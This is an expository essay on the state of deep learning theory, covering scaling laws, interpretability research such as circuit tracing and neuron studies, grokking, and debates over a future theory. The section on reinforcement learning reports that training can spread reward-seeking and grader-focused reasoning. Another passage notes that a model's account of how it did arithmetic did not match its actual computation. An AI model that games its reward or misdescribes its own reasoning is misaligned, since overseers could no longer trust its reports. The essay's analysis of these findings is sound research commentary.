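OpenAI had some success predicting how often GPT-4 would solve coding problems from a standard set. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. But OpenAI also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, on a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds or by its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

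In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results on 46 tasks to check how often such forecasts work. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it got worse with scale, jumped, went up and down, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up could also alter the pattern, and the choice of text used to measure the loss could change which of two training datasets looked better.

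*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports experiments in which models with the same validation loss had about the same ability on other tasks, whether they were trained on fresh text, repeated text or paraphrases. This is more encouraging than what Lourie's team found but doesn't contradict it, since these models were closely related and shared the same validation text. Loss seems to be a good guide to ability when little else varies, so it may be less reliable for a company deciding whether to change its training data.

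### Where the exponents come from

None of this explains why the loss follows a power law. Part of the difficulty is that quite different mechanisms can produce one, so the curve is weak evidence for any of them. In a model that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a network learns separate skills, the most useful first. If the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then after the network has learned n skills, the ones it hasn't learned contribute a loss of about 1/n^α. In the kernel theories described earlier, the power law comes instead from the way a kernel's eigenvalues shrink. A convincing theory would also have to predict the exponent from measurements of the data alone.

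*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurable facts about text to predict how a language model's performance depends on the amount of training data. The first is that the correlation between two tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−r). The second is that the next token gets easier to predict with more context. The uncertainty that reading further back could still remove falls as n^(−s), where n is now the length of the context.

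In a sample of D tokens, random noise produces spurious correlations of about 1/√D. A network can learn to use a token n places back only if the true correlation is larger than that. The longest useful context is therefore the n at which n^(−r) equals D^(−1/2), which is D^(1/2r). Putting this into the second fact gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−s/2r)

For example, if r were 1 and s were 0.4, the exponent would be 0.2. With 100 times as much text, the useful context would be 10 times as long and the excess loss would fall to 40% of its former value.

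The formula contains no constant fitted to a learning curve. Cagnetta and colleagues measured r and s in two text datasets, TinyStories and WikiText, and the predicted exponents closely matched those of GPT-2-style and Llama-style models that they trained from scratch. By the standards set out earlier, this is an advance on a fitted law, because the experiments could have disproved the prediction and one can tell from the formula which property of the text to change to get a different exponent.

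The theory predicts only one of the several exponents that engineers use. It applies to models limited by data, and doesn't predict how loss depends on model size or computation. Both collections are small, and one consists of simple children's stories written by a language model. The argument also assumes that a network learns every correlation that stands out from the noise, which depends on the architecture and the training. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems, and it remains open for the mixtures of web text, code and mathematics used to train large models.

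### Which traits will reinforcement learning spread?

After learning to predict text, current language models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. This can make unintended habits more common, such as reasoning about what the grader will reward instead of about the task. The loss on text doesn't measure such habits, so forecasting them requires a different theory.

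Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It lets researchers compare arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The team tested it on several models and versions of reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake.

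A simplified calculation shows how variety could do this. Suppose each update multiplies the odds that a model uses a strategy by e^a, where a is the extra reward the strategy brings. A trick that works in only one environment has a = 0.2, and a general strategy that works everywhere has a = 0.1. After 100 updates in a single environment, the trick's odds have grown by a factor of e²⁰ and the general strategy's by e¹⁰, so the model ends up favoring the trick. If engineers instead spread the 100 updates evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick's odds grow by a factor of only e², or about 7, while the general strategy's still grow by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This assumes that whatever the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others.

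How common a trait is at the start also matters. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over. The boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Another paper, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the group Geodesic, illustrates how traits that are already common can grow fastest, so much of the outcome may be settled before reinforcement learning begins.

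This work can forecast results about as well as the study of loss could before 2020. Its prediction about variety gives the direction of a change but not the size. If researchers have to measure the pressures during a run, they can use the framework to find where a change came from. But to forecast a large run, they would also need to know that pressures measured in small runs stay the same or change in a regular way as runs get larger. Nobody has yet published the equivalent of the GPT-4 forecast, which would be a prediction of a trait's frequency recorded before the training run.

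### Is a fitted curve a kind of understanding?

By Hitchcock and Woodward's definition, a scaling law explains something, because engineers can choose N and D and the loss changes as the formula predicts. But its range is narrow, like that of Kepler's third law. Predicting the effect of better data, rather than more data, requires a new set of runs. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which cleaner text lowered the best number of tokens per weight.

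The exponents depend on the size of the models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies that leave out the constant E find a loss falling as about C^(−0.05). The refitted Chinchilla formula, which includes E, reproduces that slope only for models of about a billion weights, so the agreement among these studies does not establish the slope as a basic fact about language. At Chinchilla's size, the formula gives a slope of about 0.014, so ten times more computation would lower the loss by less than 3%, instead of the 11% implied by C^(−0.05).

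Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws had to fail at some point. Under their law for computation C, the loss falls as C^(−0.050) indefinitely. But if data D grows only as C^0.27, and the loss can't fall faster than D^(−0.095), then in the long run it can't fall faster than C^(−0.026). Their measurements showed no sign of a breakdown, and they found the contradiction only by comparing one fitted law with another.

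A scaling law may not predict the effect of changing something that was held fixed in every run, even within the range of model sizes tested. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines what happens when every run in a fit has the same number of tokens per weight. If that number is 20 and both exponents are 0.35, the model-size term (with constant A) and the data term (with constant B) shrink in proportion, so the fit can determine only their sum. A = 400 with B = 1,141 fits exactly as well as A = 700 with B = 285, and both give a model with a billion weights an excess loss of 0.57. But if an engineer trains that model on 200 tokens per weight, to improve a small model that is cheap to run, the first pair of constants predicts an excess loss of 0.41 and the second predicts 0.53.

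## How much is known about the mechanism inside a trained network?

A scaling law can forecast a language model's loss without describing how the model predicts the next word. A mechanism account describes those internal steps, and to produce one, researchers have to examine the inside of the trained network. They have come closest to a complete account with a tiny network that does one kind of arithmetic.

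### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump known as grokking.

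Nanda's team then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, stored as a sine and a cosine, which together give a point on a circle. For numbers modulo 7, each step could be a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, so 3 becomes 154.3° and 6 becomes 308.6°. The network combines the two points using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. The result is the point at 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, or two steps. The remainder after dividing 9 by 7 is indeed 2. Going round the circle has done the division.

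Finally, the network gives each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the computed one:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, one circle isn't enough, because the points are so close together that some wrong answers score 0.998 out of a possible 1. The network used five circles with different step sizes (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a full turn) and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, since numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another.

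The evidence for this account is unusually good. If the network works this way, its output should depend on ten directions in the hidden layer's activity, a sine and a cosine for each circle. When Nanda's team kept only those ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer equal probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%.

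Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, they could see what happened before the jump. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about 9,400, it gradually switched to using the circles, although test accuracy barely moved. The memorised answers then faded and test accuracy jumped. So the change was much less sudden than it looked. But these measurements require knowing which circles the network ends up using, and Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

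### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called the previous method the "clock" and described a second, the "pizza", which other networks use for the same task. A pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, so the network can still read off the answer.

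On that circle, a pizza network should give a weaker signal for 3 + 6 modulo 7 than for 1 + 1, because the halfway point between 3 and 6 is only 0.22 from the centre, while the halfway point for 1 and 1 is on the circle, at a distance of 1. A clock network should give equally strong signals for both sums.

Zhong's team found the pizza algorithm in networks whose attention was fixed to be uniform and the clock algorithm in ordinary ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that a single network can also run several methods in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all these solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. That may be right, but predicting what will happen when a particular part of a network is removed still requires the detailed description.

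Even the field's best account of a mechanism has a narrow range in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense. It correctly predicts the effect of deleting a direction, but not which method a network will learn if we change its attention.

### Turning an account into a proof

Deleting parts of a network is a good way to test an account of how it works, but the result is an average over the inputs tried, so an account can pass while being wrong about rare inputs. A stricter test is to use the account to prove something about the network's behavior on every input.

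In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can find a network's exact accuracy by trying them all. This is a valid proof of the accuracy, but it is very long and requires no understanding of the network.

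Each network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof that uses this fact can group inputs that share the same largest number, last number and strongest competitor, then check only the worst case in each group instead of every input. An even shorter proof treats the attention and the copying separately and assumes the worst case for each.

| Proof | Combinations to check, roughly | Average accuracy it guarantees |
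|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 64⁴, or 16.8 million | 99.9% |
| Use the account to group inputs | 64³, or 262,144 | 98% |
| Consider the parts separately | 64², or 4,096 | 83% |

Across 102 ways of constructing such proofs, shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees. The trade-off between length and tightness is therefore a useful way to judge such an account. It is hard to get a short proof with a tight guarantee from a vague or mistaken account, even one that sounds convincing.

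The method scales badly, though. Every account leaves small discrepancies that follow no pattern, and a proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst direction. A hundred discrepancies of 0.1 each would typically add up to about 1 if their signs were random, but the proof must allow for 10. In a network with billions of weights, these allowances could easily make the guarantee worthless.

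The attempt to write proofs also exposed a gap in the account of modular addition. Researchers knew that the hidden layer multiplied sines and cosines, but not exactly how its ReLU units did this. Nearly two years after Nanda's team described their own network as fully reverse engineered, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that the units in pizza networks approximate an integral. Each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve.

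### Tracing a language model's steps

It isn't obvious what the parts of a language model are. A single hidden unit, or neuron, often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in a layer's activity.

For example, two neurons could represent three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own, although each concept has its own direction. As long as only one concept is present at a time, the two neurons' values together identify it.

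A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large dictionary. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It uses features to approximate what the feed-forward layers compute, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes the activity at one place. Replacing those layers with the transcoder let them calculate how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output. They drew the result for each prompt as a network of arrows called an attribution graph.

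In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

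When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

The model's ordinary addition was nothing like the tiny network's. For 36 + 59, one path produced an estimate near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but didn't match the graph.

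### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases are therefore best read as evidence that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample of how the model works.

In an 18-layer test model, the best transcoder led to the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident, so agreement across all prompts would probably be higher. For each prompt, they also add correction terms, called error nodes, which make the graph's output match the model's exactly. But nobody can interpret these terms, so some of the computation remains unexplained.

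The graphs don't explain attention either. They show what information the model moves from earlier words, but not why it attends to those words. Researchers then prune each graph, which typically removes nine tenths of its nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group the nodes by hand to fit the diagram on a page.

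A more worrying possibility is that the graph reaches the right answer in a different way from the network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this in an artificial network whose real steps were known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, because its training penalizes using more features and the shortcuts used fewer. This fault hides steps rather than inventing them, so it is a reason to doubt graphs that show no intermediate steps, but not a strong reason to doubt the Texas step.

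Interventions in the original model help test the graph, but not every successful intervention is independent evidence. Lindsey and colleagues explain that some effects on early features will match the graph automatically because of how they hold activity fixed. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Austin" becoming "Sacramento".

Sparse autoencoders also have problems, because their reconstruction of a network's activations can look accurate by percentage while losing most of what separates a good model from a mediocre one. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders then available into a single layer usually made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That estimate relies on extrapolating scaling laws, and the tools have improved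 since, but a high percentage can still hide a large loss.

Sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard software detected signs of social emotion in a dead salmon because the researchers had deliberately left out a statistical correction. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. At a minimum, it seems, readers should expect researchers to run the same analysis on an untrained network.

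### The return to single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. Cammarata wrote that most neurons in modern language models are readable without a second network to untangle them. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

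Cammarata thinks that when a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, it is usually because what it detects has expanded in steps. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is ignored. They still contrast sharply with a 2023 study of a one-layer model, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. But the models, tools and scoring have all changed since then, so we can't tell from these results how much neurons themselves have changed.

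Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more precise tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in another Qwen model, the loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

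Both numbers are a little less impressive than they look. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted predicts a 2.9% rise in loss for a model with about 30% fewer weights. And it is much easier to tell the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text than from similar passages that leave it inactive. Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test, replacing a removed neuron's activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, though only where the neuron fired strongly.

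Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. They describe a neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

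Because of the words "at once", a neuron that serves one purpose in one sentence and an unrelated purpose in another would pass this test. Anyone predicting what the neuron will do next would still need to know both.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore cleaner in percentage terms but have many more active parts to explain. Readable neurons would greatly help researchers explain the mechanism, but a list of what every neuron responds to is still far from an account of how thousands of them work together to produce one word.

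### Full explanations or useful tools?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for that fuller account. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now works on a Google DeepMind team that has largely stopped aiming for it. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

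The Anthropic team that produced the attribution graphs made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less. Another is that investigators of recent misbehaviour need to know what a model was representing when it acted. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

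An interpretability tool can be useful without explaining the network's mechanism. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Making that comparison didn't require knowing how the rest of the model used those neurons.

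The case for tools is that researchers can measure their error rates now, while a full explanation may never arrive. But an error rate applies only to the kinds of behaviour someone has tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire papers, points out that the field began partly to anticipate problems that had not yet appeared. A detector that works on known examples of deception might miss a new kind, and without an account of the mechanism, researchers would have little reason to think it wouldn't.

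Cammarata's results could weaken one of the main arguments against seeking a full explanation, which was that it would take too much work. If neurons are readable, AI agents could examine millions of them. But the two large teams had several reasons for their choices, and the urgency Lindsey describes would remain even if neurons were easy to read.

### Do separate networks learn the same internals?

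An account of a network's mechanism is worth more if it also applies to networks other than the one researchers studied. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world, even when some train on images and others on text. To compare a vision model with a language model, they took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the 10 pictures that the vision model represented most similarly to it and the 10 captions that the language model represented most similarly to its caption. They then counted how many of the listed pictures had their own captions on the other list.

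Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks also had representations more similar to one another. But even the most similar language and vision models shared only about 1.6 of 10 neighbours on average (a score of 0.16), compared with about 0.1 of 10 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

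In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that how similar two networks appear depends on the measure. Measures that compare the overall pattern of distances between items tend to give larger networks higher scores, whether or not the networks have anything in common. In a space with a million dimensions, ten random points are all almost equally far apart, so two unrelated networks could produce nearly the same pattern of distances and be scored as similar.

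Gröger's team corrected for this by shuffling the items to find the score each measure gave when there was no real match. After the correction, most of the convergence in the global measures disappeared, including agreement about the exact distances between items. Agreement about which items were neighbours remained. This supports the weaker claim that networks increasingly represent the same items as similar.

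Even that agreement is weak evidence about mechanisms. In modular addition, clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so the numbers can have the same neighbours in both even though the networks compute the answer differently. Conversely, two clock networks that used different circles would follow the same procedure but give numbers different neighbours. If consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, while at 35/113 of a turn they are 42 and 71.

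### Why does a mechanism form?

Examining a network's internals can show that it adds numbers by rotation, but not why training produced that method instead of a table of memorised answers. Explaining that requires a theory of training, which is one reason Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to support each other.

Theorists have a partial explanation of grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) starts from the fact that weight decay penalises large weights. Memorising needs more weight as the number of training examples grows, while a general method needs about the same amount for any number. Suppose that memorising takes one unit of weight for every 100 examples and the general method takes 20 units in total. With 4,000 examples, memorising would take 40 units, so training should eventually favour the general method, even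 if the network learns to memorise first. With 1,000 examples, memorising would take only 10 units, so training should favour memorising.

This reasoning led to the surprising prediction that a network that has already learned the general method should go back to memorising if training continues on a much smaller dataset. The researchers confirmed this in experiments and called the effect "ungrokking". Because nobody had reported the effect before, the confirmed prediction is stronger evidence, by the standards set out earlier, than another explanation of the original jump would be.

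Efficiency can't be the whole explanation for grokking. Nanda's networks needed weight decay or another form of regularisation to grok, but in 2023 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues showed that a network on a different task could grok without any. They explained the delayed generalisation as a late shift from the lazy regime, where internal features stay fixed, to the rich regime, where they change.

Neither theory explains why the general method uses circles. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) addresses that question for a simplified network with one hidden layer. It proves that each hidden unit responds to a single frequency in the solution with the largest margin, which is the one that separates right answers from wrong ones most clearly for weights of a given size. Training often moves networks towards large margins, so this result gives a reason for the circles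 to appear. The proof doesn't cover the transformer that Nanda's team studied, and according to the paper, it is still difficult to explain theoretically how transformers do modular addition.

The corresponding theory for language models barely exists. The skills model of scaling laws suggests that a network learns frequently useful skills first, which might explain why a step that links cities to states forms at all. But it doesn't predict whether a network will learn the two-step route through Texas, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, or both.

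## How do researchers rate the theory today, and why do they differ?

Researchers who know the same theorems and experiments rate the theory differently, mostly because they disagree about what a theory should do and how soon one might arrive. Fourteen theorists promised a scientific theory of deep learning in the title of a paper published in April 2026. The same month, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong replied that the theory so far had mostly explained things people already knew.

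### The case for a coming theory

Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity.
3. Coarse measurements, such as the loss, follow simple laws.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training.
5. Networks with different designs, trained on different data, often end up alike.

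Some of the laws are exact. In the two-weight network with the loss ½(ab − 1)², a² − b² never changes during training if the learning rate is tiny. A run that starts at a = 1 and b = 0 therefore ends where ab = 1 and a² − b² = 1, at about a = 1.27 and b = 0.79. Infinitely many settings have zero loss, and the conserved quantity determines which one training reaches. Similar laws hold for ReLU networks and attention layers, although training on small batches slightly breaks them.

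Other laws came from experiments. Late in the training of a classifier, the last hidden layer gives all examples of a class nearly the same representation, and the class averages spread out as evenly as possible. Measured from their common centre, three classes end up 120° apart and ten classes about 96° apart. Theorists later derived this pattern, called neural collapse, from the standard loss with a little weight decay.

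Work on hyperparameters has produced rules that engineers can use. In plain gradient descent, if they double both the batch size and the learning rate, training follows nearly the same path in half as many steps. For optimisers like Adam, theorists recommend multiplying the learning rate by only √2 when the batch size doubles. In research on the similarity between networks, two image generators with different architectures made almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

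This is good evidence that deep learning has regularities worth explaining, but weaker evidence for a single theory that explains them all. The five lines also overlap. The edge of stability appears under both simple laws and hyperparameters, and μP, the rule for carrying settings from small networks to large ones, under both limits and hyperparameters.

Simon and colleagues also answer several objections, including that competent people have tried for decades and failed. They reply that the large networks worth studying are recent, that experiments now produce results quickly, that many more people are working on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades. The last point would apply equally to a field that was never going to succeed. The first is stronger, because some of the patterns appeared only when models became large.

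Another objection is that theorists study networks much simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of whole language models will take a long time, but they expect "local theories" of particular parts to be useful in the meantime. Besides μP, they cite some newer optimisers and a method, based on the neural tangent kernel, for tracing a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. But they admit that theory plays little part in daily practice and that training large models "remains more alchemy than science".

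### Two sceptics

Three years earlier, Jesse Hoogland had criticized the classical theory in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023), writing that most of its results are "not actually deep, about learning, or even theories". Hoogland faulted its assumptions, the limits it studies, the quantities it measures and its goals.

Universal approximation theorems prove that a large enough network can come as close as we like to any continuous function, but Hoogland objects that they don't constrain how efficiently it can do so. Theorems about the benefits of depth do address efficiency, but they use contrived target functions, such as a zigzag. Each extra ReLU layer can double the zigzag's number of straight pieces, so 20 layers of two units each can produce about a million pieces, while a network with one hidden layer needs a unit for nearly every bend. This proves that depth can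 help enormously, but few practical tasks require learning such a function.

Hoogland also dismissed the neural tangent kernel and the VC dimension, and thought that generalisation bounds served mainly as "political benchmarks". Hoogland thought the most promising alternative was singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the weights. A commenter called interstice replied that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory did this less well than the kernel theory Hoogland had dismissed.

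Much of Hoogland's criticism was right about the theory it described, but it applies less well to the programme of Simon and colleagues, who agree with some of it. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case bounds, and they too think the lazy limit leaves out something essential.

LawrenceC (2026), in *Quick Paper Review*, called the learning mechanics paper a manifesto, though a clear and valuable one, and thought it made a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. Theorists had mostly used learning mechanics to explain known results after the fact. The one clear application was μP, which people could have found by experiment or with a toy model. LawrenceC thought that even complete success would fall short of a theory of deep learning, because learning mechanics doesn't try to explain the algorithm inside any particular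 network.

The complaint about retrodiction is fair for most of the work, but too strong as a general rule. Einstein's retrodiction of Mercury's orbit counted in his favour, and so should the scaling exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from the statistics of text, since neither relied on a constant fitted to the result. The objection about toy models is also too strong, because a short calculation that shows why wide layers need smaller learning rates is still theory, and its simplicity counts in its favour. The objection does, however, weaken the claim that engineers needed the difficult theorems.

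Accounts differ somewhat on how much engineers use these theories. LawrenceC had heard from deep learning engineers that academic theories of this kind were not useful for language models. Imbue, which supports the research, says that companies use μP to train production-scale language models. Both may be right, since LawrenceC treated μP as an exception and most companies keep their settings secret.

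### A partial change of mind

Days later, LawrenceC became slightly more positive. In a comment under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the random-label experiments, LawrenceC attributed the change to conversations with the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob and further reading of the papers that Simon and colleagues cite.

The main change was in LawrenceC's view of the field's history. LawrenceC had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but Yang had built on earlier research at Google Brain into how signals pass through wide networks with random weights. Theorists can calculate the size of such a signal layer by layer. If each ReLU layer has m inputs and its weights have variance c/m, the layer multiplies the average squared signal by c/2. The signal keeps its size when c = 2, but when c = 1 its average square shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over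 50 layers, which makes the network very hard to train.

There was a tradition in which results built on one another and some predictions held up in practice. That is a sensible reason to raise a forecast, because a series of connected successes is better evidence of more to come than a single success, but it doesn't mean the theory explains more than it did before.

The work on infinite width had answered some questions but had not addressed LawrenceC's other doubts. To LawrenceC, the field still seemed far from establishing a theory that explains why large networks generalise, why particular architectures work and which features networks learn. LawrenceC also still thought that the random-label experiments and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, the subject of the sequel *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, were damning for the older bounds.

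### Is the missing theory about data?

A commenter on LawrenceC's review thought the theory of training was already fairly impressive, so its failure to explain the best language models suggests that the explanation lies in the data. If the theory were worse, the commenter argued, we wouldn't know where to look. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where understanding single neurons helps show how much of the brain's complexity must come from how they are organised.

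The argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method can do well on every possible dataset. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a method has seen three of the labels. If every labelling is equally likely, the fourth label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the others are, so every method is right half the time. A method can do better only if the data have some pattern, and nobody can yet describe the relevant patterns in text very well. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but the commenter pointed out that even this is hard to derive from the loss functions of the three tasks.

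LawrenceC replied that the same theorems show that generalisation also depends on the method. A rock, for example, can't generalise from any amount of data. LawrenceC also asked why anyone should expect a theory of data to be more useful than the theory of training had been, or expect an adequate explanation to exist at all.

Experiments support the view that both the data and the training matter. In the random-label experiments, changing only the labels ruined performance on new data, which a theory of training alone couldn't explain. A theory of data alone couldn't explain why performance also got much worse when Chizat and colleagues changed only the starting weights, by making them larger.

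Simon and colleagues agree that both are necessary and count a theory of data as part of their project. That theory may be the harder part. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a researcher who works in the area and likes the programme reports not having found a satisfying theory of data yet. The closest candidate is a family of models in which the right answer depends on only one direction in the input. According to the essay, predicting scaling exponents would be a very good test because an exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training, so a theory that left out any of them would probably get it wrong.

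### Physics and the fate of the sun

Vaintrob and LawrenceC also argued about what we should expect from an unfinished theory. Vaintrob imagined people who feared that the sun would destroy the Earth and had only early twentieth-century physics. They would have had rough rules about how hot objects glow, spectra that didn't fit those rules, and a good theory of the hydrogen atom but not of most other matter. Newtonian and relativistic physics would each have worked in some conditions, and their instruments would have shown little more than the light that atoms absorb and emit.

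None of this explained the sun, but physicists who kept working on it eventually did. Vaintrob thinks that solvable networks, infinite-width limits and sparse autoencoders may be similar pieces of a future theory. Until enough pieces are in place, a theory will explain only a tiny fraction of what people observe, so its failure to explain a language model is weak evidence against it.

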